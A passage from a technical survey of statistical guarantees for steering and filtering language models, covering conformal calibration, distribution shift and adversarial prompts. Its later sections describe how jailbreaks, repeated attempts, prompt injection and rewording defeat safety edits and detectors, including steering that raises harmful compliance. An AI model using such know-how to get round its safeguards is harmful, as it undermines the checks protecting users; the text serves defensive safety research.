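Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on harm. If V is known exactly and some token always passes the filter, answers are safe with probability at least c. In practice a trained classifier has to estimate V, and neither proof covers its errors. They restore the limit on false alarms by applying conformal risk control to held-out safe answers. This works because lowering c never adds interventions, so the loss is monotone. With 99 safe answers and a tolerance of 10%, they could use the highest c at which the filter disturbs at most nine of them. No similar step restores the limit on harm, so a filter whose classifier rated every text as safe would pass this calibration and block nothing.

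### Chance-constrained inference: one prompt at a time

Mohandas certifies the hallucination rate for a single prompt. The model answers the prompt repeatedly. After each answer, an automatic verifier labels it and the procedure updates a confidence interval that remains valid no matter when sampling stops. The user receives the next answer if the whole interval falls below a set limit, and no answer if the interval lies above the limit or the samples run out. The randomness comes only from the model's choice of words, so the prompt needn't resemble any earlier prompt.

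In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the limit on the hallucination rate was 40%, with 95% confidence and at most 40 samples. The procedure accepted all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, such as questions about future events. A 40% limit is very loose, but even if no answer contains a hallucination, the formula needs about 1,220 samples to certify a limit of 5%. It needs 17 for a limit of 40%, yet Mohandas reports an average of 9.3 for easy questions, so the experiments can't have followed the formula as stated.

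The procedure also returns a new answer that the verifier hasn't checked, although the verifier has just approved many others. Returning an approved answer would be safer, and with a perfect verifier that answer would never contain a hallucination.

### Conformal tail-risk control: limiting the worst outcomes

A limit on the failure rate counts a mildly rude answer the same as a dangerous one. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen et al., 2025) instead limits the conditional value-at-risk of human harm ratings, which is the average rating over the worst share of cases. For example, a certificate might guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the worst 10% of outcomes have an average harm rating of at most 0.25.

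For each calibration prompt, the calibration procedure generates several answers, keeps those with a machine harm score below a threshold, and records the worst human harm rating among them as the loss. A stricter threshold only removes answers, so it can't increase the loss. If no answer remains, the system declines, which counts as no harm. The procedure then selects the loosest threshold for which an upper confidence limit on the tail average of the loss meets the target at that threshold and every stricter one.

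The calibration uses human ratings, so poor machine scores lead to more refusals but don't invalidate the guarantee. The main theorem is asymptotic, so the confidence level is only approximate for a real sample. Other versions are exact for finite samples but more conservative.

### Comparison with guarantees on activations

| Method | What it limits | Where the randomness comes from |
|---|---|---|
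| RADIANT's chance constraint | Edited activations with a probe score of zero or more | Flagged activations |
| MERA | The chance of adopting an edit that doesn't improve accuracy | The calibration set |
| Value-filtered decoding, calibrated | Interventions on answers that would have been safe | Calibration answers and the next answer |
| Chance-constrained inference | Hallucinations on one prompt | The model's choice of words |
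| Conformal tail-risk control | The average human harm rating in the worst cases | Prompts, answers and human ratings |

Guarantees on outputs can look much weaker for the same edit. Suppose an engineer ran all 20 of RADIANT's settings on 407 fresh questions, and the best one gave 55.5% untruthful answers, the rate for Llama-7B at Γ = 15. With a Bonferroni correction, Learn-then-Test could certify with 95% confidence only that the untruthful rate is below about 62%. The activation bound for that edit is 0.44%, but the 62% limit is far more useful because it describes what users would see.

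A guarantee calibrated on outputs is only as reliable as the judge that labels them. If the judge misses a third of bad answers and never flags a good one, a certified limit of 5% allows a true rate of up to 7.5%. Judging errors can be larger, as the flawed keyword search in the medical hazard study showed. Guarantees calibrated on activations don't need a judge of the final text, but their probes also depend on labels.

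Apart from chance-constrained inference, these methods also need future prompts to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, or to come from the same distribution. Even then, they guarantee nothing about any particular prompt. Prinster and colleagues point out that an average guarantee is better suited to deciding whether to deploy a system than to deciding on a single action. A system could fail often on hard prompts and still meet the overall limit, just as an edit could fail on a small language group.

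*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li) addresses this by letting the threshold vary with features of the prompt. This protects hard prompts only to the extent that those features identify them. By contrast, LiSeCo's guarantee holds on every prompt but covers only the probe's score.

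## Prompts from outside the calibration distribution

When prompts no longer follow the calibration distribution, part of a guarantee may still hold. How much of it holds depends on how the distribution has changed and on what the engineer can learn about the new prompts without labelling them.

### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. If an edit fails with probability at most γ under the calibration distribution P, then under a new distribution Q

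Q(failure) ≤ γ + TV(P, Q)

Failure is an event, so its probability can't change by more than the largest change in any event's probability. This bound holds for any edit, probe or distribution shift. The table applies it to the edit in the running example, a fixed shift of 3, which fails on 5% of flagged activations before the distribution changes.

| Change in the flagged scores | Total variation | Bound on failures | Actual failures |
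|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts now score 51 | 1% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Mean rises from 1 to 2 | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 39% | 44% | 8.2% |

The bound is almost exact when a few prompts change completely, but very loose when every score moves slightly, because total variation does not depend on how far a score moves. The changes in the first and last rows are equally large in Wasserstein distance.

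Small changes also add up across coordinates. Suppose an activation's 128 coordinates are independent Gaussians and the mean of each rises by half a standard deviation. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is then 99.5%, so the bound is useless. The probe score's distribution may have moved much less, so an engineer should apply the bound to the score.

Real prompts from two sources often barely overlap. On an even mix of old and new prompts, no classifier can identify the source correctly more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a classifier reaches 95% accuracy, TV must therefore be at least 0.9. Classifiers can tell Korean prompts from English ones more accurately than that, so the TV between them is above 0.9.

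### A changed mix of inputs

An engineer who knows the likelihood ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the calibration distribution and q is the distribution of new data, can correct for covariate shift by weighting each calibration example by w(x). The weighted failure rate then has the same expected value as the failure rate on new data. This requires p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is, because weighting can't make up for examples that the calibration distribution never produces.

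Even with full overlap, reweighting can waste most of the data. Suppose flagged scores average 1 in English and m in a second language, both with exponential distributions. The ratio is

w(s) = (1/m) · e^(s(1 − 1/m))

The weight grows quickly with the score, so the estimate depends heavily on a few extreme English examples. For how often the shift of 3 fails, 2,000 reweighted English scores give about as precise an estimate as 500 fresh scores from the second language if m is 1.5, and about 70 if m is 1.9. At m = 2, the variance of the estimate is infinite.

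The ratio is usually unknown. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must answer a minimum share of new prompts while keeping its error rate below a limit. The engineer has labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new. The paper proves that if the engineer knows only an upper limit on the ratio, no procedure can match what is possible when the ratio is known, however much data there is. It also gives a guarantee for estimated ratios, which assumes that the shift follows a fixed division of the inputs into cells.

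In a simulation with 1,024 settings, the procedure issued a certificate in 583 with known weights but in only 8 with estimated ones. None of those certificates was wrong, whereas a simpler plug-in method without a formal guarantee clearly broke its limits in 662 settings. When tested on a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) to questions about news stories (NewsQA), the procedure issued no certificates.

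A certificate about the probe score doesn't need reweighting, because counting failed edits on new prompts requires no labels. Reweighting is useful for guarantees about harm, where someone has to judge each answer.

### A changed share of harmful cases

If the share of harmful examples rises from π to π′ and each class keeps its distribution of activations, two weights are enough to adjust the calibration data for the shift, π′/π for harmful examples and (1 − π′)/(1 − π) for harmless ones.

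Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured the loss caused by this correction. Their guardrail lets a classifier act on a request only if a confidence score exceeds a threshold, and certifies that the classifier is right on at least 90% of the requests it acts on. They tested it on CLINC150, a dataset of user requests, some of them out of scope, using five trained models and 30 random splits for each. The dataset already contains a shift of this kind, since 18.2% of its official test requests are out of scope, compared with 6.25% of the requests they used for calibration and evaluation.

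They then raised the out-of-scope share to 30%. With the old threshold, the classifier was right on only 75.3% of the requests it acted on. Reweighting with the true shares restored this to 93.5%, but the classifier acted on only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it acted on 68.7% of requests and was right on 86.7% of those, below the 90% target.

An engineer can estimate the new share of false answers from the classifier's outputs and its known error rates, but RADIANT's probes are badly suited to this. On Llama-7B they flag about 98% of false answers and 78% of true ones, so if the share of false answers rises by five points, the flagged share rises by only one. A one-point error in measuring the flagged share therefore causes an error of about five points in the estimate.

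### A changed relation to harm

If a company decides that its chatbot's medical advice now counts as harmful, the distribution of prompts stays the same, so every likelihood ratio equals 1 and reweighting the calibration data has no effect.

Priye and colleagues simulated a change of this kind by turning a share of confident, correct outcomes into errors. When they changed 5% of these outcomes, a threshold calibrated on new labels brought precision back to 91.3%, but the classifier acted on only 51.7% of requests. When they changed 10%, they could not certify a threshold in any repetition.

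A monitor can detect such a change only from labels, and only slowly. Priye and colleagues used a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints. When 2.5% of outcomes had changed, it detected the shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

By a rough calculation, a single test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 540 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5%. If reviewers label 5% of answers, the system will have given almost 11,000 answers by then, with about 270 more errors than it would have made at the 5% rate.

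### A bound from distance and sensitivity

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, propose a bound for covariate shift that does not require the likelihood ratio:

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + ρL

ρ bounds the Wasserstein distance between the old and new input distributions, and L bounds how fast the loss can change as the input moves. Moving the inputs by at most ρ on average can therefore change the average loss by at most ρL. L is the product of the loss's sensitivity and the model's sensitivity.

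For a language model, L is likely to be very large. A crude upper limit on L is the product of the layers' largest stretch factors. If each of 32 layers can double a difference, that product exceeds four billion. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound would be uninformative for all but tiny shifts.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats any two inputs as equally likely to be harmful. A filter that calls every prompt harmless has zero sensitivity, since its output never changes, so the bound implies that no change in the mix of inputs can raise its error rate. But the error rate does rise if new prompts come from topics where harm is more common, even though each prompt keeps its relation to harm. A sound bound would also need a limit on how fast the chance of harm changes between neighbouring inputs, which can't be determined from a model's weights.

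The gap does not affect a certificate about the probe score, because the score depends only on the activation. A failure count has unlimited sensitivity because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, but the engineer can replace it with a loss that rises gradually. With the best choice of slope, the bound gives the same guarantee as a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, so it covers only shifts within that radius.

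### Shifts that nobody has measured

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. In its system, a language model chooses from a fixed list of options and declines if the estimated risk of error exceeds a threshold. The researchers use Learn-then-Test to certify the threshold for each kind of data they have calibration examples for. For other data, they can only count how often the error rate exceeds the target.

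One study calibrated two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four ordinary tasks and two datasets that stood in for shifted data. It then tested them on nine other shifted datasets, with three training runs for each model, which gave 27 tests per model. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the answered prompts. With a risk score learned from several signs of uncertainty, the smaller model exceeded the target in 5 tests and the larger one in 3. The smaller model answered only 38% of the prompts, and the larger one only 56%. With the model's highest probability as the score, certified in the same way, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 tests and the larger one in 5.

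Under some shifts, no confidence threshold keeps the error rate low. On customer requests to a bank and on financial tweets, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

### RADIANT on other questions

Nguyen and colleagues computed the edit for Llama-7B from TruthfulQA, then applied it to TriviaQA and to NQOpen, which is built from real search queries. The table shows the share of truthful answers.

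| Dataset | No edit | ITI | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQOpen | 18.5% | 18.9% | 22.1% |
| TriviaQA | 92.3% | 94.2% | 96.5% |

RADIANT's benefit carried over to both datasets and was larger than ITI's. NQOpen has about 3,600 questions, so a gain of 3.6 points is well beyond sampling error. The TriviaQA figures are harder to interpret because the unedited model chose the right option on only 33% of multiple-choice questions, yet the judge rated 92% of its written answers as truthful.

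Nguyen and colleagues did not report how many edited activations crossed the probe's boundary on the new questions, so it is unknown whether the certificate also held there. An edit can still improve answers after its certificate has failed. When the mean flagged score doubles in the running example, 78% of the edited activations still cross the boundary, which may be enough to improve the answers. The certificate can also hold while the benefit is lost, if every edited activation crosses the boundary but the later layers respond differently to the new prompts.

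There is some evidence that the edit acted differently on the new data. The divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit was 0.04 on NQOpen and 0.09 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.07 on TruthfulQA.

The certificate may still have held, because Γ = 15 allows a lot of drift. Recording the edited scores on NQOpen would show whether it did, and the dataset has more than enough questions to test a failure rate of 1%.

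### Edits under changed prompts

NQOpen and TriviaQA consist of ordinary questions in English. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test larger changes to the form of a prompt. They choose the strength of an edit on held-out ordinary prompts and keep it fixed. Then, without changing the meaning of the questions, they add text that gives the model a role, relabel the answer options from letters to numbers, translate the questions into Chinese, or encode them in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

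The table gives the average probability of the intended answer for a version of ITI that adds a probe's direction to the output of one layer. Both models are Llama 2 chat models.

| Prompt | Hallucination, 7B model | Refusal, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no edit | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary, edited | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Role text, edited | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Relabelled options, edited | 0.68 | 0.79 |
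| Base64, edited | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Relabelling the options removed more than half of the edit's gain on hallucination, although no user would consider the relabelled question a different one. The same change slightly raised the score on refusal, so the direction of the effect was hard to predict from the kind of change. The Base64 result may have little to do with steering, because models of this size may not be able to read Base64, and guessing between two options gives about 0.5.

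Ding and colleagues also required each method to control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve the model's general abilities and keep at least 80% of its score under every change. For refusal, they compared this version of ITI with contrastive activation addition on four models. None of the eight combinations of method and model met all three requirements, and only one met the 80% requirement.

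In the refusal test, the edit moved the 13B model's activations further under Base64 than on ordinary prompts, with the average size of the change rising from 54.7 to 62.4. The changes also became more uniform, as their average cosine similarity with the mean change rose from 0.60 to 0.91. The edit was working as designed inside the model while the model's answers were no better than guesses, so a monitor that tracked only activations would have reported no problem.

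In languages with little training text, activations can also fail to produce the expected behaviour. A 2026 study of such languages found that models represented requests as harmful but did not refuse them. A probe for harm could still flag the right activations, and an edit could still move them across the boundary, but an engineer would have to check in each language that crossing it leads to a refusal.

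### Detecting unfamiliar prompts

A system can recognise unfamiliar prompts and weaken its edits on them, but this makes a chance constraint harder to satisfy. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) adapts the strength of an edit to how well the input fits the distribution of known activations, which helps keep the text coherent. In the running example, however, the most unusual activations have the highest scores and need the largest shift. If the system halved the shift of 3 for every score above 2, the edit would fail on 13.5% of flagged activations instead of 5%.

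Declining to answer is safer, because if the system withholds any answer in which an edited score is still zero or more, no released answer contains a failed edit, whatever the distribution. But nobody can say in advance how often the system will decline on new prompts, and it can still release bad answers whose edits all succeeded.

To protect against unfamiliar prompts, the detector would need its own guarantee that limits how often one passes undetected and leads to a bad answer. Engineers can easily calibrate the false alarm rate because that requires only familiar prompts. But to limit the missed cases, they would need examples of the unfamiliar prompts, which they don't have.

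Saeed and colleagues found that an input's distance from known data, used alone, predicted errors little or no better than chance. It ranked a wrong decision above a right one 54% of the time on the smaller model and 50% on the larger, where chance is 50%. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions that resembled the calibration data.

Detectors that monitor a stream of prompts do better, but each type misses some kinds of change. The table shows how often three detectors flagged a complete change in the stream within 200 prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model.

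| Detector | New subject area | Changed mix of classes | Altered answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from known inputs | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated risk of error | 97% | 0% | 20% |
| Mix of predicted answers | 94% | 99% | 64% |

The third detector detects changes in the mix of classes because it compares how often the model gives each answer with how often it did before. Saeed and colleagues set every detector to raise false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged streams, but this one did so in 10%.

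The response to an alarm also has to work. On MMLU, an exam of academic subjects, the larger model's error rate exceeded 10% in every stream. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm still left the error rate above 10% in 84% of streams.

### Fresh samples from the new distribution

A more reliable approach is to keep collecting calibration data while the system is in use. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this approach to electricity grids. Operators must know whether losing any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible outage is slow, so they skip it for outages that a quick approximate score marks as safe.

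Manoharan first calibrated the skipping threshold on past data so that at most 15% of skipped outages would cause an overload. When the load on the grid grew, the true share reached 50% to 86% on two of three test grids. Updating the threshold over time did not solve the problem. On the largest grid under heavy load, 97% of the outages had a score that predicted no overload, but all of them would have caused one. No threshold can detect overloads that the score fails to predict, and the same limit applies to a threshold on a probe's score.

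The solution was to draw a random sample of outages in each time window, run the full calculation on them and set the threshold from the results. This kept the share within the limit on all three grids and avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. Because the sample comes from the distribution in use, the method needs no likelihood ratio or radius, but the sample must be random and the check of each case must be trustworthy.

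That check is exact and takes almost no effort when a steering certificate is about the probe score. If the certificate is about harm, a person or a reliable judge has to label every sampled answer, and the sample has to be large enough that a good edit is likely to pass. If 59 sampled answers contain no failures, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, but an edit with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time.

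Priye and colleagues calculate how many examples give an 80% chance of passing when the error limit is 10%. A single group with a true error rate of 5% needs 179. With 50 groups, such as 50 languages, each needs 450, or 13,407 if the true rate is 9%. Each sample also covers only the period it came from, and a hostile user can change prompts before the next sample.

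## Prompts chosen by an adversary

A chance constraint allows an edit to fail on a share γ of prompts, which works when prompts arrive for reasons unrelated to the edit. An adversary looks for the prompts on which the edit fails and sends only those. The constraint doesn't limit how often one person can send such prompts, because it only limits how common they are in ordinary use.

### Repeated attempts

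Even an attacker with no skill succeeds eventually. Suppose each attempt is a fresh prompt from the calibration distribution and involves one flagged activation. The chance of at least one failed edit in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − γ)^k

| Failure rate γ | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 69 |
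| 0.44% | 4% | 20% | 36% | 157 |

The last row sets Γ = 15 in the bound that holds for any distribution shape, so it shows the attacker's best odds under that bound. With the running example's exponential scores, the attacker would need about six million attempts at Γ = 15 for a 50% chance of success.

The formula suits an attacker who will accept any failure by the model. Someone who wants one particular harmful answer has to keep attacking the same request, and some requests are harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by drawing each request's success rate from a beta distribution, a standard family for random probabilities. For one such distribution with mean 5%, the chance that k attempts all fail is 19/(19 + k), which shrinks roughly like 1/k rather than exponentially. Fifty attempts then succeed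 72% of the time, compared with 92% if every request had a 5% success rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses the same kind of power law in measured jailbreak success rates.

In tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, retries also raised the success rate by less than the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for a single strong attack on that model, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

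### Ambiguity sets and adversaries

An ambiguity set helps only if it contains the adversary's distribution. In the running example, the edit with Γ = 15 fails on original scores of 16 or more. An attacker who sends only such prompts, in their natural proportions, raises the average flagged score from 1 to 17. This shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 16, but the edit withstands a shift of only 0.60 at a 5% tolerance. Raising Γ can't bring an attacker who sends only prompts on which the edit fails inside the certified ball, because the edit fails at most 5% of the time on any distribution in the ball.

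A guarantee against an adversary therefore needs a limit on what the adversary can do. Suppose the attacker starts from an ordinary prompt and can move its activation by at most r. The matching set of distributions is a type-∞ Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution reachable by moving each activation by at most r. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) contrasts this limit on the largest displacement with an ordinary Wasserstein ball's limit on the average displacement, which lets some activations move farther if others move less.

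The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that the exact worst case for the type-∞ ball is the average, over the calibration examples, of the highest loss within distance r of each one. For a linear probe, this means counting the edited activations that lie within r of the undesirable side. In the running example, if r is the largest change in a flagged score before the edit, the requirements for a 5% tolerance differ greatly between the two balls.

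| | Average move limited | Every move limited |
|---|---|---|
| Γ needed for a radius of 0.5 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Largest radius that Γ = 15 withstands | 0.60 | 13.0 |

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) applied average-cost balls to neural networks. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) notes that type ∞ is the same as the usual attack model, where the attacker perturbs each input by a limited amount, and that an average-cost attacker with the same radius is strictly stronger.

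Limiting every move still gives only an average guarantee over starting prompts. Up to 5% of them may fail, and an attacker can start from one of those. Classical certified robustness instead guarantees, for each input separately, that no change smaller than r alters the result. In the running example, an activation with an original score of s keeps a negative edited score under any increase smaller than 1 + Γ − s. An engineer can compute this margin for any recorded prompt, but doesn't know in advance which prompt an attacker will start from.

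### From wording to activations

Attackers change words, so the engineer also has to turn a limit on how much the wording can change into a limit on how far an activation moves. The usual tool is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), every existing upper bound on the constant requires bounded inputs. A finite vocabulary keeps a model's inputs bounded, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that the constant of one attention layer then grows no faster than the square root of the prompt's length. But the bound for a whole model is still the product of its layers' bounds.

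*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) measured how much accuracy transformers lose when their Lipschitz constant is kept small. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant of at most 10 reached a validation accuracy of 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for a normally trained one. Matching the normal model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. If the bound for an attention head were close to that, a margin of 13 would cover input changes only up to about 10⁻²⁶³, which is far smaller than the change from swapping one word. The model's true sensitivity may be much lower, but no useful bound on it is known.

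For a single short prompt, testing every variant can replace the bound. A 20-token prompt, with Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, has about 640,000 variants that differ in one token, and an engineer could run the edited model on all of them. But about 195 billion variants differ in two tokens.

Certificates exist for milder changes, such as random ones that preserve a prompt's meaning. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that these changes shift the average output of a model's components in a consistent direction, and that correcting the shift makes more examples certifiable. This guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker's changes, because they aren't random.

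### A certificate from random masking

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by adding randomness to the prompt. They certify a detector that scores a prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The system independently hides each token with probability β and gives the masked text to the detector. The final score g(x) is the detector's average score over all possible maskings, and the system flags a prompt if g(x) is at least a threshold τ.

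Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful prompt x to produce x′. With probability βᵈ, the mask hides all d replaced tokens, and the detector then sees exactly the same text as it would for x. At worst, every other masking scores 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the altered one. These maskings have total probability 1 − βᵈ, so

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ)

The certificate holds for every choice of d replacements and doesn't require knowledge of the detector's internals. It guarantees nothing if g(x) is 1 − βᵈ or less.

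In the main test β was 0.1, so even a perfect score of 1 on the original prompt guarantees a score of only 0.1 after one replacement, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. To certify anything, Chen, Wei and colleagues set the threshold at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the detector flags a prompt if about one masked copy in 22,000 looks clearly harmful. They tested detectors built from four language models on 50 harmful requests, with a million masked copies of each. The average number of replacements covered ranged from 1.0 for Vicuna-7B to 2.0 for GPT-4o. On a smaller set of configurations, the average fell to zero when they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5.

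They chose the low threshold by looking at scores on harmless prompts, but they don't offer this as an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. The small radius is less disappointing than it looks. By their annotation, changing about three tokens is enough on average to remove the harmful meaning from these short requests, so a detector that still flagged the changed requests would be wrong.

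The certificate covers replaced tokens, not inserted ones, and a paraphrase usually changes more than two tokens. It also covers only the detector's decision, not the model's answer. An engineer could apply the same formula to an activation edit by letting g(x) be the share of masked prompts on which every edited score ends below zero. But even if the edit never failed on the original prompt, guaranteeing 95% success after one replacement would require β to be at least 0.95, so the model would have to answer after seeing at most one word in twenty. Masking suits a detector because a few alarms among many masked copies are enough, whereas an edit has to work nearly every time.

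### Steering on reworded questions

Without certificates, the evidence on how well edits withstand adversarial prompts comes from experiments. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, steered five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters towards six personas, using yes/no questions. They compared four ways of computing the edit, including a difference of means and a version of ITI. Automated tools then substituted synonyms or altered characters in each question, searching for a version close in meaning to the original that made the steered model answer wrongly.

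The main measure is the share of questions on which steering still pushes the answer in the intended direction. The largest fall was from 74% to 10%, for an edit along the main direction of variation in Qwen3-14B's activations. With ITI on the same model, the share fell from 90% to 44% for one persona but stayed at 50% for two others. It did not fall in 8 of the 36 combinations in the main results, and in all 8 steering had pushed only about half the answers in the intended direction to begin with.

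The probability of the intended answer also fell, usually to 0.28 or less. This is weaker evidence against steering because the search stopped once the probability fell below 0.3, so every successful search ended with a low value. Rewording could also change an answer that steering had not caused. On one persona, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the intended answer with probability 0.94 without steering and about the same with it, and rewording reduced this to about 0.14.

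Le and Le also reworded the examples used to build the edit, then reran an automatic method for choosing which layer to edit. Their summary says the choice shifted by up to 17 layers, but their detailed results include average shifts of 20 for two combinations. With ITI, the choice shifted by at most seven layers in the main results. RADIANT also uses calibration examples to choose its layer, but it applies a different rule, and it is unknown how stable that rule is under rewording.

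### Steering and refusal

An edit can also unintentionally weaken a model's defences. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used contrastive activation addition to steer six chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They then sent the models 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates, and had another language model judge the replies.

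Depending on the trait, steering raised the attacks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak template, the changes were typically below 15 points. In the worst case highlighted, Qwen 14B complied with 4% of plain harmful requests when unsteered, and with 80% when steering towards self-awareness was combined with a simple attack.

The direction of each edit predicted much of its effect. Earlier work had found a refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Edits against this direction made attacks easier, while edits along it did the opposite. Under one of the templates, the correlation between an edit's alignment with the refusal direction and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five models, but it was absent on the smallest. Edits along the refusal direction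 also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

Removing the component along the refusal direction reduced the average effect by only 15% to 25% on the five larger models. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the component. An engineer can therefore use the angle between an edit and the refusal direction as a warning, but an edit at a right angle to that direction isn't necessarily safe. RADIANT's chance constraint applies only to the probe's direction and doesn't limit an edit's effect on refusal.

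### Edits that pass ordinary checks

Ordinary safety checks may not reveal the damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five methods to make chat models less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. In the results below, they designed the edits to preserve refusal of harmful requests and tuned the edits' strength on both kinds of request. They then tested each of 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts.

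The table gives a safety score from 0 to 1, based on an automatic harm detector, and the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, no edit | Change | With jailbreak prompts, no edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
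| Gemma-2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Most of the edits would have passed a check on plain requests, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. But safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations. These edits were designed to increase compliance, so edits towards harmlessness may not have the same effect. In a second experiment, closer to truthfulness, edits that made models follow the documents they were given instead of their own outdated knowledge also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

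Goyal and Daumé looked at Qwen-7B's activations to find out why. Harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, so an edit that encouraged compliance with harmless requests also encouraged compliance with the jailbroken ones. Such an attack could work differently against a method like RADIANT, by moving an activation to the desirable side of the probe so that the edit never runs. The chance constraint doesn't limit harm missed this way.

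These three studies bear only indirectly on RADIANT because none of them tests a chance-constrained edit. Most of their edits add a fixed vector, whereas RADIANT applies an affine map to selected attention heads, and only when those heads are flagged. The closest test of an edit with a guarantee is the adaptive attack on BarrierSteer, and the attack's success rate varied widely between models.

Some evidence also favours steering. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) argues that steering resists override instructions better than a system prompt does, because a user can write text that contradicts the prompt but can't directly access the activations. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), researchers built steering into a 3-billion-parameter model during pretraining, then trained an attacker to write prompts that undo it. The attacker defeated up to 95% of steered concepts in the comparison models,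 but only 2 of 37 and 1 of 33 in two versions of the new method. This is a large improvement against one trained attacker, but it doesn't bound how many concepts a better attacker could defeat.

### Retry limits, attacked data and layered defences

A defender can respond to the retry calculation by limiting attempts. With a failure rate of at most 0.44%, 11 attempts have at most a 4.9% chance of producing a failure, even if failures are correlated. The defender could then claim that *a user who sends at most 11 prompts from the calibration distribution, each with one flagged activation, has less than a 5% chance of causing a failed edit*. Across the service, 1,000 such users could still cause up to 49 failures on average. The claim doesn't cover someone who opens many accounts, or who finds a working prompt on a private copy of the model and needs only one attempt.

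One defence against adversarial prompts is to recalibrate on attacked data. Le and Le recomputed their edits from reworded examples, which partly restored steering on reworded questions for two of the four methods, mainly on the larger models. Performance on ordinary questions mostly stayed the same. The layer-selection method often failed to pick the layer where the new edits worked best. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones. Adding attackers' prompts to the calibration data also gives attackers some influence over the edit, which carries the risks of corrupted examples.

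If 59 fresh, independent prompts from the same attack cause no failures after recalibration, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that this attack, as it was run, causes a failure less than 5% of the time. More tests without a failure would lower that percentage, but the claim still wouldn't cover other attacks. Willison (2026) makes this point about 6,000 failed prompt injections. If they were independent samples of one kind of attack, they would put its success rate below 0.05% with the same confidence, but they give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

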